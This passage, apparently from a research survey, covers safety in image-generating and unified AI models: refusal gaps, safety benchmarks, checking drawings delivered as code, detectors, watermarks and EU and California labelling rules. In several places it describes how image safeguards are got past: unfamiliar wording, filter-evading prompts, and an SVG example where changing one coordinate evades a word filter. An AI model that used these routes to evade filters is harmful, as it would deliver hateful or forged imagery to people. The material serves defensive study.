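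The second experiment tested whether the models had memorised whole pictures. The researchers invented words for shapes, positions, colours and patterns, so that a four-word prompt specified a simple image. They trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. The models drew the new combinations well, so they had learned how each word should affect a picture, but they usually answered incorrectly when asked what a word meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place about 97% of the time, yet did worse than chance when asked which position a word referred to. When asked which shape a word referred to, it was right about 23% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

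This is probably partly because the training examples all went from a name to a picture, and none went from a name to a description. Similarly, a language model that learns "A is B" from text alone often can't answer a question that starts from B. The experiments therefore show only that learning to draw something doesn't automatically teach a unified model to talk about it. They don't rule out that such a model could connect the two kinds of knowledge.

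### A refusal that stayed in the text

Aerni and colleagues then tested how this might affect a safeguard. They chose a harmless subject to stand in for a forbidden one and trained Janus-Pro, using text alone, to refuse requests for pictures of it. The model refused most requests with familiar wording, but far fewer with wording that the refusal training had not covered. It could still draw the subject, and whether it refused depended mainly on how the request was worded.

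This safeguard was deliberately simple, and the results varied a good deal between training runs. The researchers had also created the gap themselves in an earlier stage of training. Refusals are also known to fail on unfamiliar wording in text-only chatbots, so that part of the result isn't specific to images. The model's surviving ability to draw matters more, because the safeguard fails completely whenever the model draws without first deciding whether to refuse.

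In many open unified models, the software inserts the marker that starts an image, so the model has no opportunity to write "I can't help with that".

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* with a benchmark of 2,939 harmful requests, including 630 for text and 390 for new pictures. Show-o2 refused 52% of the text requests, Harmon 43% and Janus-Pro 40%, but none of the three refused any of the picture requests. When a picture was safe, the model had not refused but had drawn something harmless, perhaps through lack of skill.

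Training a language model to generate images can also weaken its existing refusals. Peng and colleagues compared a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, with unified models built on it. For harmful text requests, the total probability of first tokens that would begin a refusal was 94% for the original model, 17% for a unified model called Tar-7B and less than 0.01% for another called Bagel. The share of safe answers fell from 98% for the original model to 66% for Tar-7B and 51% for Bagel.

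This resembles the damage to Llama 3's language skills when Shi and colleagues trained it on pictures, and it makes it harder to claim that weaker safety training plays no part. But the damage isn't inevitable, since Show-o2, built on the same text model, still gave safe answers 89% of the time.

Commercial systems have more chances to refuse, because a chat model usually reads the request before image generation starts. However, Lee and colleagues found that when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused image requests, the surrounding system always did the blocking, whereas GPT-5 mostly wrote its own refusals to text requests. OpenAI's replay of GPT-4o conversations shows that text refusals can still prevent unsafe images if the product places them before image generation.

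### Moving a safety signal from text to pictures

Developers can also connect a text model's internal representation of harm directly to an image generator. Poppi and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of prompts through a text model such as Llama 3.1. Each pair contained a safe prompt and an unsafe prompt that described nearly the same scene. They subtracted the model's internal vector for each unsafe prompt from the vector for its safe partner, then averaged the differences to get a direction that points from unsafe towards safe.

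The vectors in an image generator's text encoder have a different length and arrangement, so the direction needs translating. The group learned the translation from 27,000 harmless texts, mostly everyday captions and encyclopedia passages, by matching the two models' vectors for each one. The generator then adds the translated direction to its own vectors for every prompt:

new vector = old vector + α × safety direction

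A larger α steers the generator more strongly towards safe pictures but changes the picture more. With one simple translation method, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 30.7% to 11.0% in FLUX.1-schnell and from 38.4% to 17.1% in Qwen-Image. A direction computed inside each generator, using unsafe prompts, did about as well, reducing the shares to 8.5% and 16.3%.

Pushing the vectors in a random direction hardly helped in FLUX.1-schnell, where 28.1% of pictures were still unsafe. In Qwen-Image it reduced the figure to 22.2%, so much of the apparent improvement from the safety direction could come from disturbing the vectors in any direction. The random push also made Qwen-Image's pictures match harmless captions noticeably less well, an effect that was much smaller with the safety direction.

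These results suggest that text models and image generators represent some harmful content in similar ways. All the generators in this test were diffusion models with a separate text encoder. In a unified model, the same change could affect the model's text as well as its images.

### Opinions in comics and in text

The opinions a model expresses, like its refusals, may differ between text and images. An informal test from 2025, posted on the forum LessWrong, found that GPT-4o expressed more opinions when it drew comics than when it answered in text, but the experiment used only about seven prompts and 30 samples. Comics also need characters with something to say, so the drawings may reflect the conventions of comics rather than views that training had suppressed in the text. A fairer test would compare the comics with written comic scripts instead of direct answers.

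In a peer-reviewed study, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) found that ChatGPT showed political leanings in both its text and its images, though their strength and direction depended on the theme. ChatGPT also repeatedly refused to produce content representing some mainstream views.

### The same risks across seven tasks

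Most safety tests cover one kind of task, so it is hard to tell whether a model handles text better than pictures or was just asked easier questions. UniSAFE has 6,802 test cases across seven tasks. For the four tasks that produce images, Lee and colleagues started from 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and wrote test cases that lead to each picture through a text request, an edit to an existing picture, a combination of two pictures, or a series of edits. The individual parts of a test case often look harmless, and only the resulting picture breaks the rules.

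Three AI models judged every result, and their severity ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human reviewers. The table shows the percentage of results that the AI judges rated harmful for some of the 15 models tested. The last column gives the range across the three tasks that produce text.

| Model | Text to image | Editing | Combining pictures | Series of edits | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
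| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 5.5–12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 26.5–36.4 |
| Bagel | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 42.0–54.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 22.6–50.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 32.8–44.3 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 41.9–43.1 |

GPT-5 produced harmful pictures several times as often as harmful text. Gemini also produced harmful pictures more often than harmful text, but by a smaller margin. However, the Gemini results come from two different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. The pattern was weaker among the open models, and for Nexus-GEN it disappeared or reversed, depending on the task.

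The comparison between text and pictures is also less controlled than the comparison among picture tasks. The text tasks start from a different set of 1,226 descriptions and cover different categories of harm. These differences could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of a gap as large as GPT-5's.

Among the picture tasks, the commercial systems scored worst on safety when they had to combine pictures or edit one repeatedly. The open models OmniGen2 and Nexus-GEN scored best on those tasks, but they rarely manage a complicated series of edits, and a failed edit counts as harmless, like a broken picture. Their low harm figures are therefore not good evidence that their safeguards work.

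Lee and colleagues asked each model to judge whether its own output was unsafe. The leading models' answers matched the outside judges' only about 60% of the time. A model that often misjudges its own finished images would be a poor choice as the only check on them.

The percentages depend heavily on the benchmark. UniSAFE's judges rated 64% of Janus-Pro's text-to-image results harmful and 66% of Show-o2's. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, about 34% of the pictures from each model failed at least one of two safety checks. The two groups used different prompts and judges. When Peng and colleagues used a larger judge, the share of responses rated harmful in context rose from 23% to 31% across all their tasks.

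### Two commercial image models in January 2026

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, with their built-in safeguards on. Google has since released newer versions of its model, so the figures describe early 2026.

The first test used 315 openly harmful prompts in eight categories. Nano Banana Pro and Seedream each refused about 21% of them. If harmless pictures count as safe along with refusals, Nano Banana Pro was safe 52% of the time and Seedream 40%, according to the detailed results. The summary of the same test gives 60% and 48%. Nano Banana Pro ranks higher in both, but the unexplained eight-point difference is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

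Gemini 3 Pro, the language model behind Nano Banana Pro, gave safe answers 88% of the time on the text benchmarks in the same report. The text and image tests contain different requests, so the difference between the two scores would be misleading. Still, starting from a language model with good text safety didn't give the image model a comparable score.

Nano Banana Pro often draws a milder version of the request instead of refusing. Seedream refuses sexual requests more often, but when a request gets through, it often produces a distorted picture that still contains the harmful idea. Both were weakest on disturbing and violent content, where the unsafe rates passed 76% and 69%.

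Ma and colleagues then used prompts designed to get past safety filters. The table shows the results for the harder of two sets, with 100 prompts per category.

| Category | Nano Banana Pro: refused | Nano Banana Pro: harmful picture | Seedream 4.5: refused | Seedream 4.5: harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2% | 25% | 58% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 10% | 25% | 57% | 19% |
| Hate | 43% | 33% | 11% | 84% |

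Seedream produced fewer harmful pictures than Nano Banana Pro in two of the three categories. Its serious weakness was hateful imagery, including historical hate symbols. The report's leaderboard rates Nano Banana Pro as far more robust, with a score of 54% against Seedream's 20%, but this score counts only harmless pictures as safe, so Seedream's refusals don't raise its score.

A final test drew on China's rules for generative AI, which cover legal violations as well as offensive content. Nano Banana Pro produced unsafe pictures for 28% of the requests and Seedream for 32%. Nano Banana Pro did best on violent and sexual content, where its rate was about 9%. Both systems had particular trouble with privacy and intellectual property, where a picture can break the rules without looking harmful.

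## Checking images that arrive as code

The safety tests of commercial systems described so far covered raster images. Drawing code is harder to check because an output classifier needs pixels and a word filter misses any meaning in the code's numbers.

Suppose a service allowed smiling faces but banned frowning ones. This code draws a smile:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="gold"/>
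  <circle cx="37" cy="40" r="4"/>
  <circle cx="63" cy="40" r="4"/>
  <path d="M 30 62 Q 50 82 70 62" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
</svg>
```

The last shape is the mouth, a line that runs from (30, 62) to (70, 62) and bends down towards (50, 82). Changing 82 to 42 bends the line upwards and turns the smile into a frown. Both files contain the same words, and the service can't block every file that contains the number 42.

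### Where the service could look

When a user asks a chatbot for the frowning face, the service can check the request before the model draws anything. A prompt filter would catch "draw a frowning face" but might miss "draw a child who has just dropped an ice cream", which contains no forbidden word.

Once the model has written the code, the service could have a language model read it and work out what it depicts. Models are worse at this than at drawing. In the VectorGym tests, Rodriguez and colleagues had an AI judge score both skills out of 100. GPT-5.1 got 93.0 for drawing from a description and 62.2 for describing a drawing from its code, while Gemini 3 Pro got 89.8 and 70.4. The judge used different criteria for the two tasks, so the size of the gap is only approximate. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) also tested models on SVG code without showing them the picture. The models had more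 trouble identifying visual properties, such as the number of shapes or the main colour, than identifying what the drawing depicted. This is mildly encouraging because a safety check mostly needs to know what a drawing depicts.

The service could also run the code on its own computers and give the resulting picture to an output classifier.

The last chance to check the image is after delivery, when the user's browser or app renders the drawing and a check could inspect the same pixels the user sees. But the code is already on the user's device and can be copied into another program, so such a check could protect a child from an unwanted picture but would do little to stop an adult who wants one.

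### Rendering the code first

The most direct remedy is for the service to render the code on its own computers. The service holds back the reply until the model finishes the drawing. It then runs the code in an isolated program with no internet access and saves the result as a raster image. If the classifier passes the image, the service releases the code. SVG files render quickly, so the delay would be short, but users could no longer watch the code appear as the model writes it.

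Other drawing languages take longer to render. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra draw with the 3D program Blender, they allowed up to 60 seconds for each preview, 180 seconds for the final picture, and six minutes in total. One of the 200 drawings still ran out of time. A service that checked Blender scripts by rendering them would need a lot of computing power for pictures that users might never look at.

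A single snapshot also can't represent a drawing that changes. A canvas program that draws a clock produces a different picture every minute, and what a game shows depends on what the player clicks. SVG files can contain animation too. The service could take several snapshots, but no reasonable number would cover everything an interactive program can show. Alternatively, it could accept only still drawings.

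Each language needs its own renderer, and a model can draw in HTML, canvas, TikZ, Python and many others. A company could sensibly start with the formats its own app displays. But if a user runs a Python script on their own computer, the company never handles the image. It could send users a checked raster image instead of the code, but then they could no longer edit the drawing easily, and being able to edit it is a large part of its value.

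None of this applies to people who run a model on their own computers. Open models already draw some things well. Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, from two Chinese companies that have generally published their models' weights. On diagrams and designs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 89.5% of the requirements and Kimi K3 met 84.7%, both well ahead of gpt-image-1.

### Classifiers trained on photographs

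An output classifier may not recognise what a drawing shows, even when it receives a faithful picture of it. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five common image-safety classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images. Four of the five used CLIP to extract image features. Some classifiers trained only on real images did worse on AI-generated ones, partly because they misclassified harmful content in an artistic style. Detection was best for sexual and shocking images, and much weaker for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V, the best model in the comparison, still missed some hateful symbols. These systems are old now, but their weaknesses are relevant here because symbols and caricatures are among the things that code draws well.

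CLIP also has trouble with vector drawings. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in the caption of each of 200 SVG drawings, so that it no longer matched the picture. CLIP's score hardly changed when the new caption gave the wrong number of objects or reversed their positions. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B detected more of these errors, but not reliably in black-and-white drawings. The group then retrained CLIP on 3.2 million captioned SVG pictures, and afterwards on human ratings, which raised the correlation between the smallest version's scores and people's ratings from 0.43 to 0.59.

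*SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness by testing models on pairs in which only one picture or description was correct. CLIP and three similar models chose correctly at least 78.9% of the time when the pair differed in which object was present, but at most 67.2% of the time when it differed in position or in which object had a certain colour or other property. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Errors about position matter because a hateful symbol can differ from a harmless pattern only in how a few plain bars are arranged.

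Neither project tested safety, and a classifier trained on CLIP's features may use them better than a simple caption comparison does. But larger vision models can also miss meaning that comes from arrangement. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) tested eight of them on pictures made of typed characters. The models often missed a harmful meaning when it came from the overall shape rather than the individual characters.

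### Pictures that are harmful because of their use

Some pictures look ordinary and are harmful only because of what people can do with them, such as a forged record or a poster with dangerous medical advice. For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for such pictures and sent them to 11 image generators, which refused only 2.45% of them on average. The researchers didn't test drawing code, but many of the requests were for diagrams, records and app screens, which code is well suited to drawing.

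They also tested safety detectors on 500 of the harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same types.

| Detector | Input | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
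| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | Picture | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate questions | Picture | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures about equally often, so it could not tell them apart on this test. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many harmful pictures when it also had the prompt. Zhu and colleagues' most successful method had GPT-5.4 check separately whether the relevant content was present, whether it could do real harm, and whether the picture's form supported that harm. They based these questions on the benchmark's categories, so the method would probably catch less elsewhere.

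A service that renders drawing code could check the request, the code and the picture. The code and the picture can reveal different things. Of the 200 questions that Astra answered about images it had redrawn as SVG, it got 19 right only from the code and 11 right only from the rendered picture. The questions weren't about safety, but the results suggest that checking both the code and the picture would catch more than checking either alone.

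### Refusing to write the code

A language model can also refuse to write the code for a harmful drawing. Refusing needs no renderer, works in any drawing language, and stops the picture even if the user planned to run the code elsewhere.

Refusals may work better for drawing code than for image tokens, because code is text and GPT-5 produced harmful text much less often than harmful pictures in the UniSAFE tests. But a model that refuses to describe something in prose may not recognise the same thing in a request for an SVG file, much as Janus-Pro missed requests with unfamiliar wording after its refusal training. Users of open models can also remove the refusals with further training.

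### How much harm code could do

Code that draws images is a poor tool for faking photographs, and someone who wants a realistic picture of a real person has much better tools.

The limits on realism matter less for hateful symbols and insulting caricatures, which need only a few shapes, and for instructional diagrams. How much they matter for imitation documents depends on the type of document. A convincing photograph of a passport needs paper texture and realistic light, but many invoices, payslips and bank statements are digital files made of text, lines and a logo. An imitation login page written in HTML can even have working text boxes, unlike a picture.

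Often the code adds little to what a person could already do. Familiar hate symbols are easy to find online, and anyone with design software can copy an invoice. If a chatbot explains a dangerous procedure in words, that is already a serious failure, even without a diagram. But pictures can make matters worse. People in the study by Zhu and colleagues judged that pictures supported the harmful purposes more than text versions did. A chatbot also reduces the time and skill needed, and it can produce many variations quickly.

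Researchers who work on SVG have tended to see little risk. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) released VFIG, a family of models that convert pictures of diagrams into editable SVG files. In a conference checklist, they wrote that the models needed no safeguards beyond standard licensing because the models "do not produce natural images, faces, or generative content with elevated misuse risk".

For VFIG, this is mostly reasonable. The models need a picture as input, so anyone who uses them to copy a harmful diagram already has the diagram. They were trained on scientific figures and other diagrams. Someone could use an editable copy to alter a document, but they could also do that with ordinary design software. The argument doesn't apply to a general chatbot, which can supply a diagram's content as well as its shapes. The absence of faces and natural images also doesn't protect against symbols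 or dangerous instructions.

The impact statement for VectorGym is narrower. Rodriguez and colleagues write that they "do not foresee direct negative societal consequences from the benchmark itself", and mention only that better SVG generation could affect professional designers. That is fair for a collection of ordinary drawings and tests, but the more capable drawing models that such benchmarks help to develop may still need safeguards.

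### The missing test

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public benchmark of harmful images delivered as code, and no AI company appears to have published a test of them. For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested its safeguards with two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Zhou and colleagues measured how well language models draw, but not whether they refuse harmful requests. The case for concern therefore rests on evidence of what language models can draw and what classifiers miss in other kinds of images.

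A direct test could start with requests like those in *FVH-Bench*, plus requests for symbols and caricatures. Researchers would give each request to the same chatbot several times, asking in turn for an SVG file, a canvas program, a picture from its image generator and an answer in prose. Comparing the refusal rates would show whether asking for code makes the chatbot more likely to comply.

The researchers would then run the code and have people judge the results. They should count refusals, code that fails to run and harmless drawings separately, because drawing badly is different from refusing. For the harmful drawings, they could use two of Zhu and colleagues' measures to rate how completely each picture realises the harmful request and how usable it is for the harmful purpose.

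The researchers would also need to score each safeguard separately on the same drawings. They would test the prompt filter, a language model that reads the code, and a classifier applied to the rendered picture, each alone and then in combination. For animated or interactive drawings, they would compare checking one snapshot with checking several.

The test also needs many harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a first-aid diagram, a sample invoice for an accounting class or a history lesson about a banned symbol. Several detectors in *FVH-Bench* flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures, but their true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, which would block 15,000 of every million harmless drawings. Researchers would need at least a thousand harmless drawings to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

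## Detecting and labelling generated images

A forged invoice can look exactly like a sample invoice for an accounting class, so a check on what a picture shows may miss the forgery. It can help to check whether AI made the picture, using a detector or a provenance mark. A detector is a classifier that looks for traces the generator accidentally left in the picture. It can examine any picture but often makes mistakes. A provenance mark is a watermark or signed record that the company behind the generator adds. It is stronger evidence than a detector's result, but its absence proves little, because many tools never add one and people can remove it.

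### Traces of diffusion and of tokens

Most diffusion models work on a small grid of values, which a decoder enlarges into pixels. This can leave faint, regularly repeating patterns that people can't see but some detectors can measure. Other detectors add noise to a picture and have a diffusion model remove it. The model tends to rebuild generated pictures more accurately than photographs, which contain detail it wouldn't have produced.

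A picture decoded from image tokens can carry a different trace, because every patch started as a codebook entry. In the earlier example with three entries, the encoder described a patch of a real picture as (0.8, 0.3), a squared distance of 0.13 from the nearest entry, (1, 0). When a model generates that token, the decoder starts from exactly (1, 0), and running the finished picture back through the encoder might give (0.97, 0.04), a squared distance of only 0.0025. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) uses this difference to trace pictures to a particular model, since photographs and other models' pictures should fit that model's codebook less well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *D3QE*, also use how often each codebook entry appears, and report that their detector works well across seven token-based models.

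These clues should be weaker in hybrids, possibly including GPT-4o, where a diffusion model produces the final pixels.

A picture drawn in code has neither kind of trace. A browser renders an SVG file the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, so any evidence must be in the drawing or the code. A bicycle with an impossible frame or a tidy comment above every shape might be a hint, but people produce both.

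### Detectors and unified models

Leng and colleagues found that unified models generally produced more unsafe pictures than diffusion models. They also tested whether detectors could recognise harmless pictures from the same seven models as AI-generated. Each model made one picture for each of 2,000 captions, half from the photograph collection MSCOCO and half from another, Flickr30k, giving 14,000 pictures in all. They ran four detectors on these pictures: the commercial services Winston.AI and Illuminarty, and the open models DE-FAKE and AIorNot-SigLIP2.

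The detectors generally caught a smaller share of the unified models' pictures than of the diffusion models'. The gap was widest for AIorNot-SigLIP2. On the MSCOCO captions, it recognised more than 81% of the pictures from each diffusion model but 60.0% of VILA-U's and 47.8% of Janus's. DE-FAKE did well on all seven models, though it scored slightly lower on the unified ones.

These figures cover only generated pictures, so a detector that called every picture fake would score 100%. They are better evidence of a gap between models than of any one detector's reliability. The types of model compared also differ in more than their use of tokens, so tokens may not explain the whole gap.

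Retraining DE-FAKE overcame most of its difficulty with pictures from unified models. Further training on 1,400 photographs and 1,400 generated pictures, 200 from each model, improved its accuracy on the unified models' pictures by up to 20%. Training it from scratch on 42,000 pictures, half of them real, brought its accuracy above 90% for every model, and it could also recognise photographs. The original detectors had probably been trained on too few pictures from unified models.

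But the improvement didn't carry over to models missing from the training data. After training on only photographs and Janus's pictures, DE-FAKE recognised Janus's pictures almost perfectly but did poorly on those from other unified models and from diffusion models. Training from scratch transferred worse than further training, probably because further training preserved some of what the detector had already learned. A detector may therefore need new examples whenever a company releases a new image model, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial service. More detailed prompts also made the unified models' pictures harder to detect, even for the retrained detector.

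A detector that is 90% accurate can still produce many false positives when most pictures are real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are generated and the detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It will flag 90 generated pictures and 90 real ones, so half of the pictures it flags will be real.

### Watermarks in noise and pixels

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the company chooses the signal in advance. With a diffusion model, the company can hide a pattern in the random noise from which the picture starts. To check a picture, software runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

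The company can also hide a message in the finished picture. One network changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and another recovers the message from them. This method works with any generator and any route, as long as the result is a raster image.

### Watermarks in the choice of tokens

With a token-based model, a signal can also be hidden in the choice of image tokens. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for watermarking text. Before the model picks each image token, software uses a secret key to split the codebook into a green list, with a quarter of the tokens, and a red list, with the rest. It then adds 2 to each green token's score.

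This multiplies the odds of picking a green token by about 7.4. For example, it raises a total probability of 25% for the green tokens to about 71%. Several tokens often suit the same patch, so the model can usually pick a green one without harming the picture.

To check a picture, the company converts it back into tokens and counts the green ones. An unmarked picture should have about 25%. The test calculates how likely it is that chance alone would produce at least as many green tokens as the checker found:

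p-value = Prob(X ≥ S), where X follows Binomial(T − h, γ)

Here S is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the green share, 0.25. The number of earlier tokens that help determine each green list is h, which is 0 or 1 in these experiments. For a picture with 256 tokens and h = 1, the test covers 255 tokens, of which about 64 would be green by chance. If 100 are green, the p-value is about 4 in 10 million.

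The weak point is converting the image back into tokens. When Jovanović and colleagues decoded images from an older generator called Taming and immediately encoded them again, only 66% of the tokens stayed the same, compared with 99.5% for text. Strong JPEG compression reduced the match for images to 31%, and a mirror flip reduced it to 1%, because each token depends on the contents of its own patch of the grid.

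The researchers made two changes to fix this. First, they retrained the decoder and a copy of the encoder so that the copy could recover the original tokens, even from slightly altered pictures. They didn't change the language model or codebook. Second, they hid a different pixel watermark in each quarter of the picture. If the watermarks are in the wrong places, software can work out how someone flipped, rotated or cropped the picture and reverse the change before counting tokens.

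The table shows the percentage of Taming's watermarked pictures that the test detected, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked pictures by mistake. TrustMark and WAM are pixel watermarks.

| Method | Unaltered | Blur, noise, JPEG and similar | Flips, rotations and crops | Deliberate removal | Compression by neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token watermark | 99 | 26 | 1 | 43 | 48 |
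| With retrained encoder and decoder | 100 | 92 | 1 | 70 | 79 |
| With retraining and marked quarters | 98 | 83 | 82 | 69 | 80 |
| TrustMark | 100 | 98 | 75 | 40 | 86 |
| WAM | 100 | 89 | 98 | 6 | 2 |

The full token method is the only one of these that stays above two thirds in every column, although the pixel watermarks usually do better with ordinary editing. The marked quarters also cause some errors, because blur or compression can make the software reverse a flip that never happened. Picture quality changed little, with FID rising from 16.7 to 17.3.

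A 1% false-alarm rate would be too high for a large service. The company running it can require a much smaller p-value, but it will then miss more marked pictures. The retraining helped most at these stricter thresholds.

When a model generates both text and pictures, a watermark detector can combine the evidence from both. Jovanović and colleagues had the unified model Chameleon generate text with a picture, then replaced some of the text's tokens at random. When they replaced 10% of the tokens, a detector using only the text found the watermark about 90% of the time, and one using both text and picture found it essentially always. Even when the text was useless as evidence, the combined test succeeded more than 94% of the time. Heavy noise in the picture made the combined test less reliable than testing the text alone, because the damaged image tokens diluted the evidence from the text.

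Other researchers have tried different remedies for unstable tokens. *ClusterMark* (2025) groups similar tokens, so a token that changes into a close neighbour can still count as green. *UniMark* (2026) aims to hide, without training, a message of several bits that could identify the service that made the picture.

The watermarking method by Jovanović and colleagues doesn't work for models that use continuous values or for hybrids that combine tokens with diffusion, such as GLM-Image. A pixel watermark is simpler for these hybrids. The method also doesn't change the language model's weights, so people who run an open model themselves can generate images without the watermark.

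### Marking a drawing made of code

An SVG file has no pixels to watermark until someone renders it. A service can add an ordinary pixel watermark if it renders the drawing and sends a raster image, but not if it sends the SVG code.

The service could instead watermark the code as text, by favouring green tokens while the model writes. But the model often has no choice of token. After `<rect x=`, the next character has to be a quotation mark, and the house's roof has to start at the height where its wall ends. The model has more freedom with colours, comments and the exact positions of clouds. It could also make a wall 40.2 units wide instead of 40 without anyone noticing.

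Changes like these are also easy to lose. A drawing program may rewrite the whole file when it saves. Wang and colleagues rounded every coordinate when they cleaned up their SVG training files, which would turn 40.2 back into 40. A screenshot preserves the shapes but none of the code. Nobody appears to have measured how well a text watermark survives in drawing code, so these are predictions based on how the format works.

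### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. A company can use it to record that AI made a picture. The company's software then computes a hash, a short number that changes if the content changes, and signs it with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from the company and that the picture hasn't changed since. The main industry standard is C2PA, which calls the signed record a manifest.

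The signature protects the record against forgery, but the record can still be lost. A screenshot copies the pixels without the metadata, and many websites and editing programs discard metadata when they save a new version of a file. If an editor keeps the old record but changes the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the editor has to add a new signed record to keep the history intact.

SVG files can hold metadata too, so a service could sign a drawing without rendering it. But when a chatbot prints the code in a reply, users often copy only the text between the opening and closing tags, and they can delete any metadata in that text without changing the drawing.

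### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty applies as far as is technically feasible, taking cost and the type of content into account. Providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with this requirement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

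Article 50 also requires businesses and other professional users to tell people when a picture is a deepfake. They must use a label that people can see or hear, whereas the provider's mark only has to be readable by software. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to add the label.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which signed the section for providers.

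Signatories normally mark images with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is yet good enough alone. Together, the marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots and even printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, usually free of charge, and try to preserve the metadata of marked images that users upload for editing.

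Detectors that look for accidental traces are optional. The drafters judged them not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements, which is consistent with Leng and colleagues' finding that such detectors transfer poorly.

### Whether drawing code counts as an image

Article 50 covers general-purpose AI systems and any system that generates text, so a chatbot that draws only in code is still a covered system. The remaining question is whether its drawings are covered outputs.

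The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code, including code in a markup language "intended to be interpreted, compiled or executed by a computing system". SVG is a markup language that browsers interpret. The exclusion can extend to comments within the code. The guidelines also exclude "icon-scale graphics" in any format, which would cover many small SVG files.

The Commission defines images as "static spatial representations encoding visual information that are capable of being seen by humans". An SVG drawing displayed on a screen fits this definition. For 3D work, the provider must mark the final image or video but not the mesh of points used to produce it.

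These passages are open to interpretation when applied to an SVG drawing. On a narrow reading, the chatbot's output is source code and needs no mark, even if the app immediately displays it as a picture. On a broader reading, the code resembles the 3D mesh, and the provider must mark the picture that the app displays or exports.

The broader reading seems more persuasive when the provider's own app shows the picture. The rule is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and the viewer sees a picture. The code of practice also treats text inside an HTML file as content that needs marking, although HTML, like SVG, is a markup language. Since OpenAI's Images 2.6 can export finished images as SVG, the narrow reading would let a provider avoid the duty just by changing the file format.

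The Commission excludes content that comes from simple data processing, and gives a rendered frame as an example. This exclusion could cover images rendered from a language model's output, but it probably wasn't meant to, because the model chose the shapes and only the rendering was simple processing.

If the chatbot only prints the code and the user renders it elsewhere, the provider doesn't produce a picture, and the exclusion for source code fits much better. The same drawing could therefore need a mark in one app and not in another. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

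### California's narrower list

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment delayed it to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The act applies to companies whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label. They must also mark images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable.

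The act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text, so it covers a large chatbot that draws pictures by writing code. But the duty to add a hidden disclosure doesn't extend to text, and the act neither defines "image" nor mentions code that draws pictures. A company could argue that SVG code is text and needs no disclosure. That argument is strongest when a chat reply shows only the code, and weakest when the company's own app displays the picture.
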